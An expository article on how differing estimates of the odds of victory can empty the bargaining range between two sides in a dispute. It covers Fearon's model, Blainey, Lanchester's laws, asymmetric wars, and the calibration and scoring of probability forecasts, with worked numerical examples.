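# Estimating relative strength in conflict, and how wrong estimates make bargaining fail

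## The bargaining model of war

Two sides in a dispute can settle it or fight over it. The settlement each side will accept depends on what it expects to get by fighting, which depends on its estimate of the odds of victory, meaning the probability that a given side wins if the two fight. If the two estimates are close, there is usually a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, but if they are far apart, each side may demand more than the other will concede. This can lead to a bargaining failure, which is a fight or other costly breakdown that leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would have. The same problem arises in lawsuits that go to trial because both parties expect to win. Political scientists have studied it mostly in war, usually with the bargaining model, which treats war as a costly way of dividing something that both sides want.

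In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the model the form later writers treat as standard. He set out to explain why two sides fight when both know beforehand that war destroys lives and wealth. Whatever division of the disputed good a war ends in, they could have agreed to it at the outset and avoided those losses.

Fearon argued that an explanation of war should compare fighting with the best settlement on offer. Many scholars had instead compared it with the status quo, saying that leaders go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose. But a government may expect a net gain from war and still do better by accepting a concession that its opponent, who also wants to avoid the costs, would be glad to make. Fearon objected on the same ground to the argument that war occurs because no world government exists to prevent it. The absence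 of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they do so when fighting is costly for both.

### The settlement range

Suppose A and B dispute a good worth 1, such as territory. Let x be A's share, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The costs of fighting are c_A for A and c_B for B, in the same units as the good.

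A's expected result from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, or p − c_A. B's is 1 − p − c_B. A therefore prefers a settlement to war when x is larger than p − c_A. B prefers one when 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently when x is smaller than p + c_B. Both sides prefer any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This interval is the settlement range, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

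If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, for a total of 0.8 out of 1. Fighting would destroy the other 0.2, so both sides do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In Fearon's own illustration, two players can agree on a split of $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

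Changing the odds of victory shifts the range without changing its width. At p = 0.9 and the same costs, it runs from 0.8 to 1. On this account, a weak state is no more likely to fight than a strong one, but it has to accept less. One side prefers war to the existing division when that division lies outside the range. If A holds only 0.3 of a good for which p is 0.6, for example, A would rather fight than leave things as they are. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) works through this case. At most one side can be dissatisfied in this way, and the other does better by conceding enough to prevent war than by fighting. If both know all the numbers and B makes a single final offer, B raises A's share to exactly 0.5 and A accepts, so there is no war.

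The costs c_A and c_B measure losses relative to the value of the prize. The same number of dead soldiers means a high c when the prize is a barren island and a low c when it is the capital. The bargaining range is therefore narrower when the sides value the prize more.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions, none of which he considers strong. First, the sides must recognise that there is one true probability that A would win, even if they do not know it. Second, they must not love risk, so each must like getting half the good for certain at least as much as an even chance of getting all or nothing. Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. If the sides dislike risk, the bargaining range is wider still. Third, the good must be divisible, so that the two sides can agree on a share within the range.

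### When the sides disagree about the odds

So far both sides have worked from the same p. Now let A put the odds at p_A and B put them at p_B. Both figures are estimates of one quantity, the chance that A wins, so B rates its own chances at 1 − p_B. A will take no less than p_A − c_A. B will concede no more than p_B + c_B. No settlement can satisfy both once A's minimum exceeds B's maximum, which happens when

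p_A − p_B > c_A + c_B.

Differing estimates of A's chance of winning rule out a deal only if the gap between them is larger than the combined costs of fighting. With costs of 0.1 each, the gap must exceed 0.2. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.69 and B puts A's chance at 0.50. A demands at least 0.59 and B will concede up to 0.60, so a deal is still possible between those values. If A's estimate rises to 0.71, A demands at least 0.61, which is more than B will concede, and no deal is acceptable to both.

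In the first of these cases, the sides already hold beliefs that cannot both be right. A puts its chance of winning at 0.69 and B puts its own at 0.50, which adds up to 1.19. Mutual optimism is the term for cases where the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. It always narrows the bargaining range, but closes it only when the excess over 1 is greater than the combined costs of war. The higher those costs, the more the sides can disagree and still have a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In Fearon's money example, the range closes once the excess passes 0.4. If each player is certain of winning, each values the gamble at $80, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much.

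One side's mistake can be enough to eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and B estimates it correctly, so B will concede up to 0.7. If A believes its chance is 0.85, it will hold out for at least 0.75, and no settlement will be acceptable to both sides.

By contrast, two sides can make large errors in the same direction and still settle peacefully. If A's true chance of winning is still 0.6, but A believes it is 0.85 and B believes it is 0.80, then A wants at least 0.75, B will concede up to 0.90, and they can settle anywhere in between. Both overestimate A's chance by at least 0.2. B is worse off as a result, because it gets at most 0.25 when war at the true odds was worth 0.30. Peace therefore depends on whether the two estimates are close, and accuracy helps only because two accurate estimates cannot be far apart.

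The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 gives an idea of how far two sides' estimates can differ. According to Fearon, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 0.95, the estimates differed by 0.45, and a settlement range would have existed only if the two empires' combined expected costs of fighting had been nearly half the value of what they were disputing in Korea and Manchuria. The two governments exchanged a series of proposals in 1903, but Russia made no real concessions, and the Japanese cabinet decided to go to war.

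If the range is empty, no settlement will satisfy both sides. War can also break out when the range is not empty, because neither side knows exactly where it ends. Slantchev and Tarar show how with a simple game in which one side makes a single offer to an opponent who may be strong or weak, and a refusal means war. Suppose the opponent would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and war again costs each side 0.1. A strong opponent will then accept no less than 0.6, and a weak one will accept 0.3. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves the side making the offer with 0.4. Offering 0.3 leaves it with 0.7 if the opponent is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to it if the opponent is strong. If the two types are equally likely, the lower offer yields 0.45 on average, so it is the better choice despite a 50% chance of war. The higher offer is better only when the probability that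 the opponent is strong exceeds 0.6.

The estimates in this example are close. The uninformed side puts its opponent's chances at 0.55 on average, and a strong opponent knows them to be 0.7, so the gap of 0.15 is within the limit of 0.2. If the strong opponent had received a share of 0.62, both sides would have been better off by their own estimates. The strong opponent values war at 0.60, and the uninformed side, left with 0.38, values war at 0.35 on average. The war results from a reasonable gamble on getting more. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon's article, uses similar reasoning to argue that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is close to explaining why a coin landed heads.

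### Fearon's three explanations

Since a settlement range exists under such broad conditions, an explanation of war between rational sides has to show why they don't settle within it. Fearon gives three possible reasons. The first is that one side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, which the other lacks, and a motive to misrepresent it because seeming stronger than it is may get it better terms. The second is a commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it. The third is that the good may be indivisible, so that no available division falls within the range.

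Commitment problems matter for any argument about estimates because they can produce war between sides that agree on every number. Fearon compares one version to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Suppose A wins with probability p_f if A strikes first and with the lower probability p_s if B does. A settlement holds only if neither side gains by attacking, so A's share must be at least p_f − c_A and at most p_s + c_B. If A's chances are 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.45 when it strikes second, with costs of 0.1 for each side, A needs at least 0.65 and B will leave it at most 0.55. No settlement satisfies both sides, as can also happen when their estimates differ, but here the cause is the advantage of striking first. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has often occurred. Even in July 1914, when leaders held strong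 views about the value of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would attack however the dispute was resolved. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of settlements and leave less room for other mistakes.

A shift in strength over time produces a second version, which he considers more common. Suppose A's odds are 0.4 today and will be 0.7 from the next period on, and both sides know it. Once stronger, A will demand more, and no promise it makes today can bind it. B compares fighting now with accepting a worse bargain for good. Writing δ for the weight that a side gives to each period relative to the one before, Fearon shows that B attacks when

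δp_2 − p_1 > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p_1 and p_2 are A's odds now and later. With δ = 0.9, and a war that costs B as much as the whole good yields in one period, the left side is 0.23 and the right side 0.01. Fighting now is worth 5 to B. Peace is worth at most 2.8, even if A hands over everything in the first period. B attacks because it fears the terms of the later peace, and need not fear a later attack at all. German leaders in 1914 watched Russian power grow with something like this in mind, Fearon argues, although he does not think the motive produced the war by itself. The same difficulty arises when the disputed good is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, in large part because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

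Fearon finds indivisibility the least persuasive of the three mechanisms. States can offer money in exchange for concessions, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or they can offer concessions elsewhere. Where only two outcomes are possible, they could in principle take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to allocate construction contracts. Two princes could have alternated yearly on the Spanish throne in 1870, but political convention ruled this out and nobody proposed it. In *Causes of War*, a lecture for students, Slantchev (2005) adds a fourth mechanism, the costs of peace. If an armed peace is expensive to maintain, states save less by not fighting and may save nothing.

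### Blainey's thesis

The idea that disagreement about strength causes war is older than the model. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey surveyed some three centuries of conflict and concluded that wars "usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" and end when the fighting has brought them to agree. He compared diplomats to merchants in a bazaar without a common currency. Each nation has a price at which it will sell a concession and a price at which it will buy one, and sometimes one side's selling price is too far from the other's buying price for a deal, which means the bargaining range is empty. In his account, contact between the nations also matters. Prussia and Afghanistan probably held contradictory views of their bargaining power in the nineteenth century without any effect, while Prussia and France held contradictory views in 1870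 and went to war.

Blainey's main evidence comes from how wars end. He argues that only fighting measures strength convincingly, so a decisive war should leave the sides in agreement about their relative strength and lead to a long peace. A long peace did follow Napoleon's defeat in 1815, whereas the next general war came within five years of the indecisive War of the Polish Succession. Blainey infers that a clear preponderance of power favours peace and an even balance does not. The bargaining model supports this inference only indirectly. If the costs of war are fixed, the bargaining range is as wide at odds of 0.9 as at 0.5, so preponderance can help only by making the odds easier to agree on. Decisive victories also change things other than estimates, such as the loser's ability to fight at all, and Blainey grants that they were not the only cause of the long periods of peace.

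Fearon accepts that conflicting estimates of relative strength can cause war, but argues that war can occur without them. Two states may agree on the odds of winning, yet one may demand too much because it overestimates how much the other minds the costs of war. A commitment problem can also lead to war, as in the case of the rising power, partly because both states agree on how strength is about to shift. Fearon also notes that Blainey attributed conflicting estimates to national moods and the evasion of reality, which leaves open whether two rational sides could continue to disagree. He interprets "relative strength" as the likelihood of military victory. The inequality requires this interpretation, but the likelihood of victory is much harder to measure than the number of armies or factories.

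## Relative strength and the chance of winning

In discussions of war, "power" can mean the material resources for fighting, the ability to use them, or the probability of winning. The resources are soldiers, weapons, and the money and industry that supply them. The ability to use them depends on training, tactics, leadership and morale. The probability of winning depends on both sides' resources and abilities, and on what each side is trying to achieve. Only this probability enters the bargaining model.

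Scholars have not always distinguished relative strength from the chance of winning. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau listed nine components of national power, including population and industrial capacity as well as national morale and the quality of government. Most statistical work now counts only material quantities, and Williams, in *The Balance of Power and War*, describes the resulting indices as proxies for power. Two governments could agree on how many tanks and soldiers each side has and still disagree about who would win. Each needs a rule, even an unwritten one, for estimating the chance of winning from those forces.

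### From forces to odds

Economists call such a rule a contest success function. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a prize such as a government licence. If S_A and S_B are the strengths of the two sides, A's odds of victory are

p = S_A^k / (S_A^k + S_B^k).

With equal forces, p is 0.5 for any value of k. The exponent k determines how much an advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. When k = 1, a side's chance equals its share of the total strength, so a side twice as strong as its opponent has a 0.67 chance. When k = 2, the same 2-to-1 advantage gives 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. It gives only 0.59 when k = 0.5, and 0.89 when k = 3.

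Suppose A has twice B's strength and both know it, but A believes k is 2 and B believes it is 1. If fighting costs each side 0.05, A will accept no less than 0.75 and B will concede no more than about 0.72. They can't settle, even though they agree about their relative strength. If their beliefs about k were swapped, A would accept anything above about 0.62 and B would concede up to 0.85, so they could settle easily.

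Disagreement about k does not prevent a settlement between equally strong sides, because both values of k give them even odds. With these costs, it rules out a settlement when A's advantage is between roughly 1.6 to 1 and 7.5 to 1. The two estimates of A's chance of winning differ most at about 3 to 1. At much larger ratios they converge, because both values of k make A's victory very likely.

Theory gives some support to the shape of the formula. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the derivations of contest functions into four types and find that all four can produce this one. A value for k still has to come from evidence about actual contests, and the shape itself is open to dispute. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a rival that uses the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio:

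p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h(S_A − S_B))),

where h sets how quickly an advantage pays off. With h = 0.02, a force of 200 has a 0.88 chance against 100, while a force of 20 has only a 0.55 chance against 10. The ratio formula gives the same odds in both cases.

Under the difference formula, extra troops also help most when the two sides are nearly equal. Hirshleifer thought this fitted military experience, and cited T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the steepest gains came near parity. A side that commits nothing keeps some chance of success under this formula, whereas it has none under the ratio formula. Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio formula suits an open battlefield where both sides are well informed, and the difference formula suits wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who tires. If so, an estimator has to know what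 kind of war it will be before choosing a formula.

### Lanchester's square law

Another way to get a rule is to model the fighting itself. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester did this in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) for battles with modern long-range weapons. He started by observing that a swordsman can usually fight only one opponent at a time, while many riflemen can fire at the same target.

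Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on each side. If every fighter puts enemies out of action at the same constant rate r, then

dA/dt = −rB and dB/dt = −rA.

Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B makes the right side of both −rAB, so A × dA/dt = B × dB/dt. These two products are half the rates of change of A² and B². A² and B² therefore fall at the same rate, and A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle.

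If 2,000 fighters meet 1,000 equally good ones, the constant is 4,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 3,000,000. When the smaller force is gone, the larger one has √3,000,000 fighters left, or about 1,730, so it has lost about 270. At the start, each member of the smaller force faces four times as much fire as each member of the larger one, and the imbalance grows as the battle goes on.

Lanchester concluded that the strength of a force is proportional to the fighting value of each member multiplied by the square of the force's numbers. Quantity therefore matters more than quality. If a machine-gunner can do the work of 16 riflemen, it takes 250 machine-gunners to match 1,000 riflemen, rather than 63, because the enemy can concentrate its fire on fewer targets. Dividing a force also weakens it. An army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 if it fights them one after the other, but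 the two armies together have nearly twice its strength.

These results assume that every fighter can aim at any enemy and switch to a new target once the first is down. If troops fire into an area where the enemy is hidden, the number of hits depends on both how many troops are firing and how many enemies are in the area. A − B then stays constant, so 2,000 fighters who destroy 1,000 have only 1,000 left. Lanchester recognised this, and also that his equations left out morale, training and leadership. The equations also assume that both sides fight to the last man, which armies rarely do.

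Lanchester's model also leaves out chance. As Hirshleifer points out, the larger of two equally effective forces is certain to win, which is what the ratio formula gives as k approaches infinity. For example, 1,001 fighters always beat 1,000 and have about 45 left. Because p is always 0 or 1 unless the forces are exactly equal, the square in the square law is not the k = 2 of the contest success function. It determines how many fighters the winner has left.

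Real battles have not followed the law closely. According to Roads to the Great War (2018), very few land battles in the data that researchers had gathered by the 1960s fitted it. The version in which losses are equal fitted somewhat better, but not well. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* finds that several air campaigns did not follow the square law either, partly because attackers and defenders do not gain equally from numbers. Lanchester had expected the square law to work best at sea and in the air, where each ship or aircraft is a separate target.

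### How forces are used

One of Lanchester's examples shows how much the outcome of a fight between the same two forces can depend on tactics. He imagined 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where neither side can pick out individual targets, the riflemen lose 16 men for every gunner they hit and are bound to be defeated. If they charge instead and lose half their men on the way, the remaining 600 can aim at individual gunners and win.

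The political scientist Stephen Biddle made a much broader case of this kind in *Military Power* (2004). The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts that he sorted theories of victory by whether they stress numbers, technology, or force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and equipment. Biddle argues that force employment matters at least as much as numbers and technology, and that it mattered more in twentieth-century warfare.

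Biddle argues that by 1914, guns had become so lethal that troops who moved in the open in large numbers could not survive. Armies responded with what he calls the modern system. Small units spread out, use cover and move independently while other units fire to suppress the enemy, and commanders hold reserves behind a deep defence. Mastering this system makes an army much less exposed to enemy weapons, including newer ones, while an army that has not mastered it may lose its numerical advantage before it can use it. Numbers can therefore be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how both sides fight.

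The 1991 Gulf War shows how counting equipment can lead to error. Before the war, academics, officials and officers forecast American losses using computer models, historical analogies and professional judgement. The closest forecast was more than twice the actual figure, and most were more than ten times too high. Biddle attributes the error to Iraq's poor use of its modern equipment. These forecasts were of casualties rather than the chance of winning, but casualties are part of the cost of fighting, so mistakes about them also shift the settlement range.

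Biddle's argument means that S in the ratio formula has to measure skill as well as numbers. This makes agreement harder, because a government can photograph its rival's tanks but cannot easily see how well the crews would fight. However, Biddle limits his claim to fairly intense land wars for control of territory, and grants that a militarily weaker state can win if it is more determined.

### Strong states that lose

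Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain why this happens. France had ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but it gave up in 1954, when it had nearly 200,000 troops there. Its decisive defeat, at Dien Bien Phu, involved only 3% of its forces in Indochina. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' organisation in the Battle of Algiers, but France still abandoned the war within four years.

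Mack's explanation is that the two sides had different amounts at stake. The insurgents could not invade France or the United States, so for the stronger side the war was limited, and its government could not mobilise the whole country. For the insurgents, who faced occupation, the war was total. They did not have to destroy the opposing army, only to hold out until the burden of the war turned opinion in the stronger country against it. After the Tet offensive of 1968, which American commanders could present as a heavy defeat for their enemy, the US government for the first time refused a military request for more men, in this case 200,000.

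This complicates the bargaining model, which treats the odds of victory and the costs of fighting as separate numbers. If Mack is right, the costs help determine the odds, because the side that minds them more is likely to give up first. A good estimate of p then has to account for how much the opponent cares, which you can't learn by counting its forces.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tested a different explanation on wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere. In wars where the stronger side still had at least a 5-to-1 advantage, the weaker side won nearly 30% of the time. At exactly 5 to 1, the ratio formula gives the weaker side a 17% chance if k = 1, and 4% if k = 2. To match the record, k would have to be about 0.5, or lower for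 larger advantages. But k depends on how power is measured. In his index, a state with a little over three times its opponent's population and troops counts as five times as powerful, so k would be higher if S were the number of soldiers.

Arreguín-Toft objects that Mack's theory cannot explain why weak states have won more often over time, or why some unequal wars end quickly. A strong state may also care a great deal about a minor war, as Britain did in South Africa because it saw the Cape as vital to its route to India. He argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies combine. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or the bombing of civilians, aims to break its will. Strong states won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while the weaker side won 63% of those in which the approaches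 differed.

That is a large difference, but it comes from few cases. His percentages for each half-century imply that the two sides took opposite approaches in only about 22 of the 170 wars. They also imply that roughly seven in ten of the weaker sides' victories came in wars where the approaches matched, which the stronger side should win according to his theory. Opposite approaches rose from 6% of these wars before 1850 to 22% after 1950, but at his average success rates, this would raise the weaker side's share of victories only from about 26% to 33%. Strategy seems to matter, but on these figures it does not account for most of the weaker sides' victories. It is also easier to classify a strategy after a war than to predict which one an opponent will choose.

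### What counts as winning

Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. His 30% is therefore the share of wars that the stronger side failed to win, including some that the weaker side did not win either. The difference between a stalemate and a victory may not matter to a guerrilla movement. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

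The odds also depend on whether they are for a battle or a war. American forces won most of their large engagements with North Vietnamese regular units, and someone who estimated the odds of winning the next such battle at 0.9 might have been right. But that estimate would not have given the odds that the United States would secure a lasting non-communist South Vietnam. Lanchester's equations apply, at best, to battles.

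Even for a whole war, p has a definite value only for a specified aim. *Why America Loses Wars* (Stoker, 2019) uses Korea as an example. In 1950 the United States set out to secure South Korea, then decided to invade the North, and China entered the war. The armistice of 1953 left South Korea independent but the North Korean government in place, so the same armies in the same war achieved the first US aim but not the second.

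In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), the political scientist Patricia Sullivan argues that how much strength matters relative to resolve depends on what is being fought over. According to her later figures, in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, 75% of major powers' military interventions succeeded when force alone could achieve the aim, after an average of 15 months. When the aim depended on the opponent's compliance, fewer than half succeeded, and the average was 36 months. Major powers presumably choose different opponents for different aims, so the aims may not explain the whole gap. The University of Georgia's *Power play* reports that a model Sullivan based on her argument gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93% chance in the 1991 Gulf War. Both estimates date from after the wars had ended.

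Two sides can look more optimistic than they are if each counts a draw as a victory. Suppose both expect A to win outright with probability 0.4, B to win outright with probability 0.3, and a draw with probability 0.3. A then puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, which adds up to 1.3 even though they agree on the probability of each outcome. If a draw would split the disputed good evenly, fighting is worth 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B before costs, so the apparent optimism doesn't narrow the settlement range.

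A and B can agree on the probability of every outcome and still fail to settle if they disagree about how a draw would divide the good. If A expects to hold 0.8 of the good after a draw, it values fighting at 0.64 before costs. If B expects A to hold only 0.3, it estimates A's share from fighting at 0.49. With costs of 0.05 each, A demands at least 0.59 and B will concede no more than 0.54, so no division is acceptable to both.

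## What it means for odds of victory to be calibrated

Suppose a general gives an army a 70% chance of winning a battle, and the army loses. The political scientist Friedman uses this case in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* to show how hard it is to call a single estimate right or wrong. The general may have misjudged the battle, or may have judged it well and been unlucky, since a side with a 70% chance still loses three times in ten. A colleague who said 30% came closer to the result, but may have badly underrated the army. One battle can refute an estimate only if the estimate was 0% or 100%.

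Friedman explains that the usual way to assess probability estimates is to judge many of them together. A set of estimates is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, generals' estimates are calibrated if they win about 70% of the battles in which they gave themselves a 70% chance, about 40% of those in which they said 40%, and so on. A single estimate can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, because calibration is a property of the whole set.

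The statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), points out that this test doesn't require anyone to know the true odds in any particular case. The cases don't have to be alike either. A siege and a sea battle can go in the same group if the general gave both a 70% chance of victory. This helps in studying war, because nobody can observe the p of the bargaining model. To check calibration, you need only a record of the odds the generals gave and who won.

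### Calibration and informativeness

If an army wins half its battles, its general can be calibrated by saying 50% before each one. That figure is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. Dawid gives the example of a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. Such forecasts are calibrated but nearly useless to a government choosing which battles to fight, because the odds are the same for a hopeless attack as for an easy one. An informative forecaster gives high odds when victory is likely and low odds when it is not.

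Statisticians call how concentrated a forecast is its "sharpness", which for a yes-or-no event means how close the forecast is to 0 or 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts by several imaginary forecasters. One knew the full current state of the atmosphere, and another gave the same long-run distribution every time. Both passed a standard calibration check. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness alone doesn't make a forecast good, since anyone can achieve it by always claiming to be certain.

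Forecasts can also be informative without being calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained only half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. These forecasts overstated the chance of rain but distinguished wet periods from dry ones. A reader with the table could correct for this by reading "at least 80%" as about 50%. No such correction would make the forecasts more informative if the forecaster always quoted the base rate.

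### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule combines calibration and informativeness in one number. The best known is the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives its common form as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If q is the stated chance of victory, the score is (1 − q)² after a win and q² after a loss, and lower is better. The general who said 70% scores 0.09 for a win and 0.49 for a loss, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

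Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so its figures are twice as large. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.19.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With the sign reversed so that lower is again better, a forecaster who gave victory a probability of q scores −ln q after a win and −ln(1 − q) after a loss. The general who said 70% scores 0.36 for a win and 1.20 for a loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the score back to 1952.

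The two scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. The Brier score for one forecast can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite if the forecaster gave no chance to what happened. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast improves the logarithmic score by only about 0.01 if the event happens, but worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

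Suppose A fights five battles, winning the first three and losing the last two. Analyst X gives A a 60% chance in each battle, while analyst Y tries to give A higher odds in the battles it will win.

| Battle | Result for A | X's forecast | X's Brier score | X's log score | Y's forecast | Y's Brier score | Y's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
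| 2 | Win | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Win | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Loss | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 5 | Loss | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | 0.67 | | 0.12 | 0.37 |

X is perfectly calibrated over these battles, since A won three of the five. Y was wrong about the fifth battle but still does much better on both scores. If Y had given A a 99% chance in that battle, Y's average Brier score would have been 0.22, still slightly better than X's, but Y's logarithmic score would have been 1.05, much worse than X's. The logarithmic score seems the better guide for a government that would not prepare for a defeat it considered almost impossible.

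### Why honest forecasts score best

Under both rules, forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they believe. Suppose a general believes that the chance of winning is p but reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls p(1 − p) the contribution of irreducible randomness, because it is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The other part, (q − p)², is zero only if q = p. A general who believes the chance of victory is 0.7 therefore expects to score 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.25 by reporting 0.9.

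If a general believes his probability of victory is p and reports q, his expected logarithmic score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), where lower is better. Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is lowest. A general who believes his probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.61 if he reports 0.7 and 0.76 if he reports 0.9. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if only honest reporting gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery define scores so that higher is better, so in their version honest reporting maximises the expected score.

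Some rules that sound reasonable lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, where higher is better. A general who believes the chance of victory is 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 0.7, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain of victory.

A strictly proper score removes the incentive to exaggerate, but a general can still honestly report a belief that is badly wrong. Governments also have aims other than a good score. They have the motive to misrepresent that Fearon described, so their public estimates may not be what their leaders believe.

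### Why calibration is hard to check in war

Calibration can only be judged over many cases. A general with a true 70% chance of winning each battle will win five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time, and one with a 50% chance will win seven or more about 17% of the time. Ten battles are therefore too few to tell with much confidence whether a general who keeps saying 70% is calibrated or overconfident. After 100 battles, the win rate will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the true chance, which is enough to tell 70% from 50% but not from 65%. If a general gives different odds for different battles, judging their calibration takes a long record for each figure they use.

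Comparing two forecasters also takes many cases. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions in which one contestant's estimates were typically 10 percentage points away from the true probabilities and another's were 15 points away. The more accurate contestant got the better score only about three-quarters of the time.

Few leaders fight even ten wars, so researchers can pool the estimates of many leaders to get more cases. But errors in opposite directions may then cancel out. Suppose one general wins 90% of the battles he gives a 70% chance of winning, and another wins 50% of the battles she gives the same chance. If they fight the same number of these battles, they win 70% overall, and their pooled estimates look calibrated even though he is underconfident and she is overconfident.

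Scores from different wars are also hard to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same cases, because some cases are easier to predict than others. Someone who correctly gives 50% odds before each evenly matched battle gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 60% when the true chance of victory is 90% is off by 30 points every time, but has a better (lower) expected score of 0.18, with 0.09 from the uncertainty of the outcome and 0.09 from the forecast error.

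Friedman lists further obstacles to testing calibration: officials rarely state their estimates as explicit probabilities, the most important estimates are often classified, and people can disagree about whether an operation succeeded. Whether the Korean War bore out a forecast of American success, for example, depends on which US aim the forecast was about. Friedman instead tested officials' calibration with survey questions, which measure their intuitive judgement rather than their estimates in real crises. Some estimates are also never tested, because when two governments settle a dispute without fighting, nobody finds out who would have won.

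### How two calibrated sides can disagree

Even if both sides had long records and perfect calibration, they could still disagree about a particular war. Suppose each side is independently strong or weak with equal probability. A wins with probability 0.8 if only A is strong, 0.5 if the two are alike, and 0.2 if only B is strong. Each side knows whether it is strong but not whether its opponent is.

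If A is strong, B is equally likely to be strong or weak, so A's chance of winning is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. If A is weak, its chance is (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. The same figures apply to B's estimates of its own chances. The table shows the four combinations, where p_A and p_B are both estimates of A's chance.

| Who is strong | A's true chance | A's estimate (p_A) | B's estimate (p_B) | Sum of the sides' own chances |
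|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| Only A | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Only B | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In 400 such wars, 100 of each kind, A would be strong in 200 and would put its chance of winning at 65% each time. It would win 50 of the 100 in which B is also strong and 80 of the 100 in which B is weak, or 130 of the 200, which is 65%. Its estimates are therefore calibrated, and so are B's. But when both are strong, each gives itself a 65% chance of winning even though its actual chance is 50%.

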